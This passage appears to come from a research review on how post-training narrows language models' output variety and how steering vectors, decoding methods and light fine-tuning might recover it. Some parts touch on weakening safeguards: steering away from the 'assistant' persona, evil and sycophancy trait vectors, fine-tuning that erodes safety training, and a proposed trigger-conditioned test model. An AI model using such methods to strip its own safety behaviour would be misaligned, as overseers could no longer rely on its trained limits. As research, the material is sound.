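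If the template only switches on narrow answers, a model trained without one should give narrow answers to bare requests, because it was trained on requests in that format. Yun and colleagues trained such a model, with mixed results. On two sets of short stories, its variety was much closer to the ordinary model's with the template than without it. On factual questions, it was at least as varied as the ordinary model without the template. Something about training on chat formatting may therefore itself reduce variety.

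Removing the template also lowered the scores of the ordinary model's answers. When a reward model chose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 805 general requests, the chosen answers scored higher with the template than without it, regardless of how many answers there were to choose from. Yun and colleagues did not report the base models' variety or compare answers of equal quality, so we don't know what share of useful variety removing the template restores.

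### Writing with both models

Instead of looking for variety in the aligned model, a program can take it from the base model. Wang and colleagues' system, released in November 2025 and called base-aligned collaboration (BACo), runs both models together and switches between them word by word. The best version follows two rules:

1. If the aligned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it.
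2. Otherwise, the base model writes the next word if its own most likely token has a probability below a set threshold, and the aligned model writes it if not.

For a question about where to go in summer, for example, the base model spreads its probability fairly evenly over many plausible places, so it generates the place. The aligned model generates the punctuation and the predictable words. Raising the threshold means the base model writes more of the text, which usually increases variety and lowers quality. In practice, the base model contributes most at the start of an answer.

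Wang and colleagues report that BACo improves diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the best competing method that needs no training. On a benchmark of requests with many possible answers, four expert annotators judged BACo's answers more diverse than those of the aligned Llama-3-8B in 79% of comparisons. They rated the quality of BACo's answers at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the aligned model, although a reward model had scored the two about equally.

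The gain was smaller when Wang and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Jiang and colleagues' open-ended requests. The share of output with a similarity below 0.6 was 15% for BACo, compared with 8% for min-p sampling at the same quality and 5% for top-p. Most answers remained similar even with the base model mixed in.

BACo's success shows that the two models complement each other, but not that the aligned model has kept any variety, because the base model could be supplying all of it. The controls suggest that the variety comes from the base model. Wang and colleagues scored each method by the range of diversity and quality it could reach. BACo scored 0.474, and choosing between the two models at random scored 0.451, although random switching added more variety in wording than in meaning. Pairing two aligned models under BACo's rules scored only 0.014.

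Related methods use the two models differently. *Mind the Gap* (2025) blends their probabilities instead of switching between models. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the base model writes several candidate replies to a Reddit conversation and the tuned model picks one. This kept diversity close to the base model's, but the tuned model wrote none of the text. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) trains a single model on BACo's outputs to teach it their variety.

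BACo provides some evidence that the aligned model can help finish an answer after the base model has taken it in an unusual direction. Researchers could test how much of this the aligned model can do alone by having the base model write only the first few words and the aligned model write the rest. If the finished answers were good and as varied as the base model's, the aligned model would have kept the ability to develop unusual ideas, even if it rarely starts them.

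### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of this work grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They supported it by turning a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 training examples. Later that year, Lin and colleagues showed that a base model could follow instructions without further training. Their method, URIAL, uses a carefully written prompt with a few examples.

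Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training data. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the dispute arose because key terms in the hypothesis, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", had no precise definition. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or new weights, and its length measures how much information the model still lacked.

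A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to raise the pretrained 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2% on school mathematics. None of the three pretrained models tested had scored above 29.6% unaided. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter version needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, while programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the post-trained version. Post-training therefore made strong performance much easier to reach, although its data included training examples for this benchmark. These program lengths are upper bounds, because shorter programs may exist.

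*Represented but misread* (2026) limits the hypothesis further. It finds that post-trained models still represent the text they read much as base models do, but use it differently when they answer a question. The changes involved weights in the early layers and affected the quality of the models' judgements, so they were not limited to output format.

Even if the hypothesis were entirely correct, an aligned model might not keep its base model's variety. The hypothesis concerns how little information it takes to turn a base model into an aligned one, and reversing the change may take much more. A short command can delete a large file, but restoring the file requires all its contents. Program length could also measure the reversal, as the number of bits needed to make an aligned model's answers as varied as its base model's at the same quality. That number could then be compared with the number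 of bits needed to teach the same variety to a model that never had it.

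## Steering vectors and weight edits aimed at diversity

Besides changing the sampling rules, prompt or prefilled text, researchers can directly change a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large enough change to either will make almost any model's answers vary, so these experiments need more controls than experiments that only change the prompt.

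### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer gives every token an activation, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes it to the next layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that a program adds to the activations at a chosen layer. Researchers usually make one as follows:

1. They collect two sets of texts that differ mainly in one respect, such as unusual stories and conventional ones.
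2. They run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer and average them within each set.
3. They subtract the second average from the first. Whatever the sets have in common, such as being stories in English, largely cancels out.
4. They add the result to the model's activations while it generates new text.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common ways to compute a steering vector. Activation addition takes the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, while contrastive activation addition averages the differences over many pairs.

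The strength setting determines how much of the vector to add. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use a form that makes the setting easy to interpret:

new activation = old activation + c × m × (v / length of v)

Here v is the steering vector, m is the average length of the activations at that layer and c is the strength. At c = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. A negative c pushes the model in the opposite direction, and a large c makes the text incoherent. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers have to find a workable strength by trial and error and that the range is often narrow.

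An ordinary steering vector shifts every sample in the same direction, so it may not increase variety. A vector for unusual stories, for example, could replace a hundred stories about a lighthouse with a hundred about the same haunted submarine, so researchers need to measure originality and variety separately.

### CreativityNeuro

*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares a steering vector with a method that edits weights without further training. The method runs the model on short creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and non-creative ones, such as "Be precise". For each set, it scores every weight by multiplying the weight's size by the size of its input and summing over all tokens. It then selects the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others, and multiplies them by 1 + α, so α = 0.5 makes them half again as large.

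Schapiro and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The first test was the Divergent Association Task, in which the model lists ten nouns as different in meaning as possible and is scored on the distances between them. On average, the models scored at the 94.1st percentile of human results with edited weights, the 93.9th with the steering vector and the 87.9th with creative example prompts. The researchers chose the best settings for each model on this same task, so the first two figures are probably somewhat too high.

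The steering vector also had an advantage over the weight edits, because Schapiro and colleagues made it from the models' own answers to the task, contrasting the highest-scoring quarter with the lowest-scoring quarter. A vector made only from creative and non-creative prompts scored 87.8, no better than prompting.

In a harder test, 720 people rated answers to two longer tasks. One asked for unusual uses of a common object, such as a brick, and the other for a game show challenge. Weight editing raised originality by an average of 0.36 standard deviations for the uses and 0.40 for the challenges. The steering vector did not reliably improve the ratings on either task. Each comparison used only 20 ordinary answers and 20 altered ones, and the significance tests treated the raters, not the answers, as the independent cases, so a few striking answers could have had a large influence.

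Measures of variety give a different picture of the steering vector.

| Measure | Steering vector | Weight edits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten most common nouns (25.5% before) | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Fall in similarity among a model's answers, object uses | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Fall in similarity among a model's answers, game show challenges | 3.0% | 5.5% |

In the object-uses task, the steering vector did not reliably make answers more original, and in that respect it failed to transfer, but it increased variety more than the weight edits did. Both methods had only small effects on similarity in the longer tasks.

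Weight editing also led raters to find the object uses less useful, and it lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 3.1 percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent the drop in accuracy by leaving out weights that were important for knowledge questions. This roughly halved the number of edited weights, but knowledge accuracy fell slightly further and the gain on the noun task grew slightly. The method thus does not cleanly separate weights for creativity from weights for knowledge. Scaling a random set of weights would show how much the selection matters, but they report no such test. They also did not compare the edited models with base models, so their results do not show whether the new variety resembles what post-training removed.

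### Pushing parallel samples apart

*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) introduces STARS, a method designed specifically for variety. STARS generates several answers to a prompt at the same time and gives each one a different steering vector. At every token, it chooses vectors that push the answers' activations apart.

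STARS measures how far apart the activations are by the volume of the shape they span. For two answers, this is the area of a parallelogram with the two activations as its sides. The area is zero if the activations point in the same direction, and it grows as the angle between them widens towards 90 degrees. It also grows as the activations get longer, so a larger volume does not always mean a larger difference in direction. The steering vectors must have the same length and be at right angles to one another. (The set of all such arrangements is called a Stiefel manifold.) Finding the best arrangement at every token would be too slow, so STARS takes a single approximate step towards it.

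STARS sets the length of the vectors it adds according to the combined size of all the activations, so they can be very large. If 20 answers have almost identical activations, a strength of 0.5 makes each added vector about 3.2 times as long as the activation it modifies. The text can still be coherent partly because STARS changes only one layer, and in that layer only the outputs of the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

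Zhu and colleagues first had small models write 20 tests for each program in a set. They scored the tests by line coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs. They also tried random steering vectors at the same strength setting of 0.5.

| Model and temperature | Ordinary sampling | Random vectors | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B, T = 1 | 5.4% | 6.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma-1.1-2B, T = 0.2 | 1.4% | 1.9% | 39.0% |
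| Qwen3-1.7B, T = 1 | 60.0% | 71.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, T = 0.2 | 4.7% | 58.4% | 91.4% |

Random steering vectors did almost nothing for Gemma, but for Qwen at the lower temperature they produced 62% of the gain from STARS. Much of Qwen's gain at that temperature therefore came from disturbing the model in a random direction, and the rest came from choosing the directions carefully.

It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects variety. At T = 1, the share of Qwen's tests without syntax errors rose from 18% to 72% under STARS. When Zhu and colleagues counted only one test per program, coverage still rose from 57% to 82%. Most of the improvement probably came from programs for which the model had previously written no working test. For Gemma, the share of tests without syntax errors fell from 90% to 80% under STARS.

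The second benchmark measures variety more directly. Models proposed four scientific ideas for each keyword, and a language model scored how different the ideas were on a scale from 0 to 10. For Qwen2.5-3B, STARS raised this score from 2.68 to 5.09 at T = 0.2, but only from 5.42 to 5.81 at T = 1. Ordinary sampling at T = 1 gave more variety than STARS at T = 0.2. The effect on originality is uncertain because, for this model at T = 1, the main results show a small rise from 6.22 to 6.30, while an appendix shows a fall from 6.13 to 5.65.

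### The Assistant Axis

Post-training may reduce variety partly by giving the model one character to play. A base model can continue a text in many voices, such as a pirate's or a priest's, while an aligned model normally answers as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this assistant character in the activations of three aligned models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

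They told each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and bard, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role. After discarding answers that did not fit the role, they averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors vary most.

In all three models, the first principal component ran from fantastical characters to assistant-like roles, and the models' ordinary answers lay almost at the assistant end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average for roles the model had fully adopted. This axis was similar to the first principal component.

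Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. With moderate steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style, especially in Llama and Gemma. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful role.

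Two experiments suggest that the axis predates post-training. Lu and colleagues first ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on role-play answers written by the aligned version and found nearly identical principal components. The base model therefore distinguishes the roles in a similar way when it reads them, although using the same texts for both models favours a match. They then took the axis from aligned Gemma and Llama models and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they continued openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore already had a related meaning in the base models, where it distinguished kinds of people.

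Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards one region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers them to it". They also found that models drifted away from the assistant end without any steering, during emotional conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The evidence supports their conclusion about characters, which post-training appears to hide rather than remove. It is weaker evidence about diversity collapse, because they did not measure how much repeated answers to one prompt varied. A model that always answers as a mystic, for example, may be just as repetitive as one that always answers as the assistant.

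Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested survival more directly. They made steering vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3, then applied them to the model after each stage of post-training (SFT, DPO and RLVR). Even vectors from very early in pretraining still brought out the traits in the final model. The steering effect fell mainly at DPO, and RLVR reduced it only slightly further. Post-training had therefore weakened the model's response to these base-model directions without removing it. A similar experiment with variety as the outcome would bear directly on diversity collapse.

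### What successful steering shows

How strongly a steering vector supports the claim that a behaviour survived post-training depends partly on which model the vector came from. If researchers compute a vector from the aligned model's activations and it produces the intended behaviour, the model must still distinguish that behaviour internally and be able to express it. A vector from the base model that works in the aligned model is stronger evidence, because it links the behaviour to what existed before post-training.

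The vectors in STARS don't support that inference. Each one combines a random direction, at right angles to all the current activations, with part of those activations. The method then adjusts this mixture to increase the spread. It doesn't use what the base model would have written, so the resulting variety could be new. Random noise inside a network can have much the same effect as a high temperature.

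Three controls would help tell recovered variety from new variety. The first is a comparison with random directions of equal size, which shows how much any disturbance of that size would achieve. The random directions need the same tuning as the real one. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors made from text in particular languages scored 65.87 on a multilingual mathematics test, and random vectors of the same length scored 62.43. According to the paper, the search for the best layer and strength can partly adapt even a random direction to the task. The comparison also needs more than one random direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered story generation, found that its single random direction clearly affected the stories.

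Vectors of equal length don't necessarily disturb the model equally either, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore adjusted each vector until it changed the model's token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They compared 320 random directions with a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. The random directions had 26.5% of the vector's effect on average, and none matched it. Yet directions that only partly resembled the vector, with a cosine of about 0.3, had 73% of its effect. Beating random directions therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the researchers have found the one direction the model uses. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds an axis similar to Lu and colleagues' and uses random directions to estimate how much of a shift along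 that axis would be explained by partial resemblance.

The second control is to hold quality fixed, as the recovery fraction requires. The third is to compare the steered answers with the base model's actual answers, including how often each kind of answer occurs. None of the studies here used all three controls.

| Study | Random directions or weights | Quality | Comparison with base model's answers |
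|---|---|---|---|
| Schapiro and colleagues | None reported | Usefulness and knowledge fell | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Random vectors at the same strength settings | Measured but not held fixed | None |
| Lu and colleagues | None in the main experiments | Fell under strong steering | Steered base models, but did not compare variety |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Random and shuffled controls | Strength chosen to keep text coherent | Used base-model vectors, but did not compare variety |

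To test for recovery, researchers could collect stories from a base model and its aligned version, run the aligned model on both sets, and use the difference in its activations as the steering vector. They would then discard steered stories below a set quality and check whether characters, places and plots in the rest occur about as often as in base stories of the same quality. If tuned random vectors did equally well, the result would be weak evidence of what the aligned model had kept.

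### Why failed steering does not prove removal

A steering experiment can fail because of how the researchers made the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examined the differences between paired examples before they were averaged into a steering vector. Differences that point in conflicting directions cancel when averaged, which leaves a short vector. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the resulting vector.

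Variety may be especially prone to this problem because stories can be unusual in many ways. One may be violent and another gentle, so averaging many of them could lose most of what made each one different. The aligned model might still be able to write all of those stories.

The place and strength of the intervention also matter. When Zhu and colleagues applied STARS to Gemma at a different point in the layer, a strength of 0.1 gave 33.5% line coverage at T = 1 and a strength of 0.5 gave 0.05%. Someone who tried only the higher strength might have concluded that the model could not write useful tests. Some behaviours may also not correspond to a single direction. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the assistant character probably do not, and that some may lie in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations.

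Luo and colleagues recommend checking a test's sensitivity before drawing a negative conclusion, by adding directions whose similarity to the target is known and seeing which ones the test detects. Researchers studying variety could train a model to give its full range of answers only when a known trigger is present, then check whether their steering method can restore that range without the trigger. If it can, a later failure to restore variety would be stronger evidence that the variety is gone, though the model might still store it in some other way.

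## Light fine-tuning and the problem of telling recovery from new learning

Light fine-tuning is further training on few examples or with few trainable parameters. It can bring out behaviour that prompts and steering vectors do not, but the results are harder to interpret because training can also teach the model new behaviour. If an aligned model writes varied stories after training on a thousand varied stories, it may have recovered its base model's habits or learned variety from the examples.

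OLMo 3's Instruct version regained variety during SFT after the Think version's SFT had reduced it, and the measurements fit either recovery or new learning. The same ambiguity arises when a little fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, and when researchers fine-tune models they have deliberately trained to withhold an ability.

### Controls for new learning

One control is to leave the target behaviour out of the training data. To test whether an aligned model has kept the ability to write varied stories, researchers could fine-tune it on web pages that contain no fiction. If its stories then became varied, the data could not have supplied their plots. But it is hard to find data that would bring out a behaviour without containing anything related to it.

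Researchers can also test the model on topics that the fine-tuning left out. If they fine-tune it on varied stories about the sea and its stories about trains become varied too, it did not copy the train stories from the examples. But it may have learned a general rule, such as avoiding the most obvious idea, which would produce variety on any topic even if nothing had survived from the base model.

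Plotting recovery against the number of fine-tuning examples shows how much training the recovery takes. Ten examples can teach a model only a limited amount, so a large recovery after ten suggests that most of the behaviour was already there. However, models can also learn some new behaviours quickly, and the curve alone can't show whether the behaviour was new.

Telling recovery from new learning requires a comparison model that never had the behaviour. Suppose the aligned model closes half the gap in variety after 50 examples and the comparison model needs 5,000. The ratio c/c₀ is then 0.01, and the behaviour was hidden. If the comparison model also needs only 50, the aligned model's quick recovery is no evidence that the behaviour survived. The two models must be similar in general ability, since a weaker comparison model would learn slowly whether or not the behaviour was hidden in the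 aligned model, which could make it look hidden when it was not.

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a capable model that lacks one particular behaviour. A cheaper option would be to teach the aligned model an invented behaviour of similar difficulty, which it can't have learned before, and count how many examples that takes.

### Losing and regaining the ability to take the other side

Dierking and colleagues caused the loss they studied, so they knew what their models could do beforehand. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions to choose from. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural-value dimensions:

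- accepting or questioning authority
- individualism or collectivism
- seeking certainty or tolerating uncertainty
- competition or care
- long-term or short-term benefits
- indulgence or restraint

They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 for each side of each dimension, for a total of twelve SFT runs per model. They held out 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

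At each checkpoint, they measured default behaviour, steerability and recognition. To test steerability, they described one side of the dimension in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly. To test recognition, they gave the same description and asked which of the two actions matched it. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model answered correctly for both sides.

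The default shifted first, with the SFT models choosing the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability fell more gradually. For Llama-3.1, it dropped from 88% to 27% after 48 training steps and to about 1% by the end of training, at 1,300 to 1,500 steps.

Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama models only on recognition questions, using the 219 to 254 training questions for each dimension. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on held-out questions after a small number of updates. The table shows the scores at the end of each phase and the results of a smaller experiment on political survey questions, where the two sides were the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans.

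| Held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDEval: default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| CDEval: recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| CDEval: steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| CDEval: steerability in the model's own words (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |
| Politics: recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Politics: steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |

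Steerability also recovered on the topics that both rounds of training had left out, reaching 94% on work and 93% on family. The default mostly stayed where the first round had put it. In ten of the twelve runs, the model still chose the trained side on at least 92% of questions, but in the run trained towards short-term benefits the share fell to 35%.

The multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, but in seven of the twelve retrained models the two letters together had less than 20% of the probability, so those scores describe only a small part of the models' output. In the other five, the letters had at least half of the probability and steerability averaged 95%, so the recovery does not depend on the seven weaker measurements.

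### Why the models failed to recognise the other side

Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model that can't tell which answer fits the requested view from one that can tell but won't give it. Most steering failures came with a recognition failure, so they classify most of the loss as "can't". But the scores suggest that the trained models may instead have learned to give the trained side's answer to any question that offered these two actions. They passed 11% of the recognition questions, less than the 25% expected from a model that guessed separately for each side. A model that ignored the description and always chose the same action would pass none.

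The free-text results support this explanation. After 1,314 steps of one-sided training, the Llama models followed both instructions on only 0.7% of multiple-choice questions. When asked to argue in their own words for the side that training had opposed, they scored 4.89, down from 6.28 before training, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. They could therefore still understand the instruction and partly follow it, although some of the ability had weakened in free text too.

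The political questions also weaken the link between recognition and steering. Before any training, the model recognised both sides on 13% of questions but could be steered to both on 46%. So on at least 33% of the questions, it followed instructions that it failed to match to an answer in the recognition test, which shows that steering does not require passing that test.

Dierking and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the improvement may be transfer between nearly identical tasks. Recognition training contains no steering prompts, but the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, show the same description and the same two actions, and have the same correct answer. Steerability also recovered in free-text prompts, which offer no actions to choose from, and this weakens the objection. However, the free-text result counts only valid answers, which made up 87% of the total on average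 and 21% in the worst run.

Recognition training also taught the models something new. It raised steerability on the political questions to 66%, 20 points above the model's starting level, and steerability on CDEval ended 7 points above its starting level. Those extra points can't be recovery. The rest of the rise could be, but training that can raise steerability above its starting level could also have retaught part of what was lost.

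On balance, the ability to take the opposing side was much closer to hidden than to removed. The free-text answers are the best evidence for this, because the models gave them before any recognition training. The rapid recovery on held-out topics is consistent with this but can't establish it, because there was no comparison model. Dierking and colleagues could add one by inventing a seventh dimension, based on the customs of an imaginary society, and counting how many recognition questions a model needs before it can be steered along it.

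After recognition training, the models regained the ability to give the other answer on request, but they still gave the trained side's answer to a neutral question 90% of the time.

### Matching the variety of human answers

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers and measured how closely the models' variety came to match. Their measure starts from the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

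C = sum of p(answer)² over all answers

The collision ratio is the model's C divided by the human C. A ratio of 1 means the model repeats itself as often as two people agree, and a higher ratio means it is more repetitive. Suppose people choose three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a model chooses them 90%, 8% and 2% of the time. The human C is 0.38 and the model's is 0.82, so the ratio is about 2.1.

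Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model close to the human distribution must also have nearly the right variety:

|C(model) − C(human)| ≤ √(KL divergence of the human distribution from the model)

The proof treats a collision as an event involving a pair of answers. The probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(KL/2). The KL divergence for pairs of independent answers is twice that for single answers, so the limit becomes √KL, where KL is the single-answer divergence. SFT reduces this single-answer divergence. If training brings it down to 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

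The bound is useful only for short answers. The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, so a 100-token answer with an average divergence of 0.01 per token has a total divergence of 1. The bound then doesn't restrict the gap, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

In the survey experiment, four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families answered questions from three large opinion surveys in the role of a person from a given demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had a median ratio close to 1. Fine-tuning on small amounts of human data made that model worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. A model can therefore get worse before it recovers,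 and someone who stops testing after a few examples could wrongly conclude that it has failed to recover.

The programming experiment compared the structure of programs instead of checking for exact matches, since two long programs are almost never identical. A value of 1 again means that the model's programs resemble one another as much as the accepted human solutions do.

| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
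|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |

Fine-tuning moved the ratio closer to 1, whether it started above or below. The starting figures for the Qwen models are less reliable because the ratio covers only programs that Python can parse, and most of their first attempts failed to parse.

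### Why a reversed collapse need not be a recovery

Collapse is therefore reversible, at least for short answers and contest programs. But the theorem applies to any model that comes close to the human distribution, regardless of what it had learned before, so these results do not show that the original variety survived the collapse.

In one of their own experiments, Skobelev and colleagues constructed an artificial language with 50,000 tokens and trained small networks to use only 32 of the most common ones. The networks never learned to use the other tokens and were severely collapsed, with a collision probability averaging about five times that of the language. Fine-tuning them on enough text from the language still moved their variety towards the correct level. They had no earlier variety to recover, so they must have learned it from that text.

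The survey experiment doesn't rule out new learning either. Its target was the variety of human answers, and it included no base models, so we can't calculate a recovery fraction from it. Skobelev and colleagues tested on people whose answers they had kept out of training, and the ratios stayed close to 1. But the questions were the same in training and testing, so a model could have learned the spread of answers to each one.

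On the largest survey, 3,000 examples amount to about eight per question, and most of the 18,270 combinations of question and demographic group in the test had no example. This small number does not establish recovery, because a model can reach a ratio of 1 by spreading its answers more evenly, without knowing what people think. Qwen3.5-2B had a ratio near 1 before any fine-tuning, but its median total variation distance from the human answers, like every other model's, was at least 0.32. With all the data, the medians fell to between 0.06 and 0.11, so the models did eventually learn which answers people give. That took up to 4.7 million examples, too many to count as light fine-tuning.

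### Retraining on the base model's answers

A more direct approach takes the missing variety from the base model and trains the aligned model to produce it. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, built a method called ReDiPO for this purpose. It has five steps:

1. The base and aligned models each write 16 answers to every prompt. The prompts are open questions, brainstorming tasks and requests for creative writing.
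2. The aligned model rewrites each base answer in its own style while keeping the content.
3. A filter removes unsafe answers and those that a reward model scores well below the aligned model's average.
4. A program pairs answers with similar rewards. In each pair, it marks as preferred the answer that is less similar to its closest match among all the answers to that prompt.
5. DPO trains the aligned model on the pairs with the largest differences.

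Training used 16,000 to 31,000 pairs and took at most about five hours on one GPU. It changed only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, a full update has a million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter builds its update from two thin matrices with 64,000 numbers in total.

The researchers then sampled ten answers to each of 100 new prompts and counted how many were substantially different. They also tried telling the unmodified aligned models to be original.

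| Model | Base | Aligned | Aligned, told to be original | Retrained | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 3.75 | 6.00 | 55% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 6.34 | 7.43 | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 5.21 | 7.42 | 62% |

The recovery fractions compare models whose answers differ in quality. On a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, the base version of Qwen scored 5.5, the aligned version 7.5 and the retrained version 7.0. Some of the base model's variety therefore came from bad answers, and the share of useful variety that returned may be higher than 55%. Retraining mostly preserved quality, although Llama's accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 74% to 68%.

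Samuel and colleagues say that post-training removes valid answers from the aligned model's output and that their method restores them. Their examples suggest that many of these answers were only hidden. When they asked for one style of combat sport, the aligned Llama model gave boxing eight times out of ten. The retrained model gave boxing four times and otherwise gave wrestling, karate, judo or Brazilian jiu-jitsu. The aligned model surely already contained the information that wrestling is a combat sport, and the retraining made it more likely to give wrestling as an answer.

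The test and training prompts came from different collections, so the model probably drew the content of its new answers from its own knowledge. But the training explicitly rewards answers that differ from the others, and learning this could raise variety on any topic. When Samuel and colleagues selected the pairs at random in the OLMo experiment, the count rose only from 5.57 to 5.76, compared with 7.43 for the full method. Access to the base model's answers therefore helped little without a strong preference for unusual ones. Removing the rewriting step from the full method lowered the count to 6.64.

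They did not report the most informative variation, which would apply the same selection to the aligned model's answers alone. If that worked equally well, the variety was already in the tails of the aligned model's output distribution. If it failed, the base model had supplied something that the aligned model rarely or never produced by itself.

Variety can come from sources other than the base model. A competing method trained Qwen on human-written stories and reached a count of 6.83 different answers, compared with 5.88 for ReDiPO on the same prompts, though its conversation score was lower, at 5.3 against 7.4. A higher count therefore does not show that a model has returned to its old distribution.

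Samuel and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't bring out the variety that their method produces. Their evidence is too narrow to support this conclusion, because all three of their prompts asked for a single unusual answer. They didn't ask for several answers at once, which recovered much more variety in other experiments.

### Turning an aligned model back into a base model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model trained to reason and follow instructions. Less than two weeks later, the researcher Jack Morris released a version that behaves like a base model. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), Morris first tried clever prompts, without success. He then reasoned that if most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a very small update might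 restore the old behaviour.

Morris, writing as jxm, describes the training in *gpt-oss-20b-base*, the model's documentation page. He trained a rank-16 adapter on three of the model's layers, with 60 million trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the model's size. The model learned to predict text from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, without a chat template. Training lasted 1,500 steps of 16 samples each, and VentureBeat reports that it took four days on eight processors.

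The resulting model continues text instead of answering it. It followed "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, and a greeting with what looks like a reader's comment on an article about cannabis. But it still reasons when it receives the original chat template, though somewhat less well, and it sometimes acts as a polite chatbot when the prompt is laid out as a conversation. The same weights can produce both kinds of behaviour, and the format of the prompt helps determine which one appears, as it did when Yun and colleagues removed chat templates.

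The small amount of training is good evidence that the general ability to continue web text had survived. The model was trained on at most about 200 million tokens, while pretraining such a model usually takes trillions. Morris also found that the converted model could recite passages from three of the six books he tried. The roughly 20,000 web pages in the training data are unlikely to have taught it those passages, so it had probably retained them from earlier training.

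It is much less clear that the conversion restored the original distribution. Morris told critics that he had recovered the base model's "distribution" with some error, but he does not claim to have recovered its weights. Neither VentureBeat nor the documentation gives a measurement of that error, and OpenAI had released no base version of gpt-oss to compare with. The training was also a form of SFT, so it moved the model towards the distribution of FineWeb pages, which may be very different from the mixture OpenAI used for pretraining.

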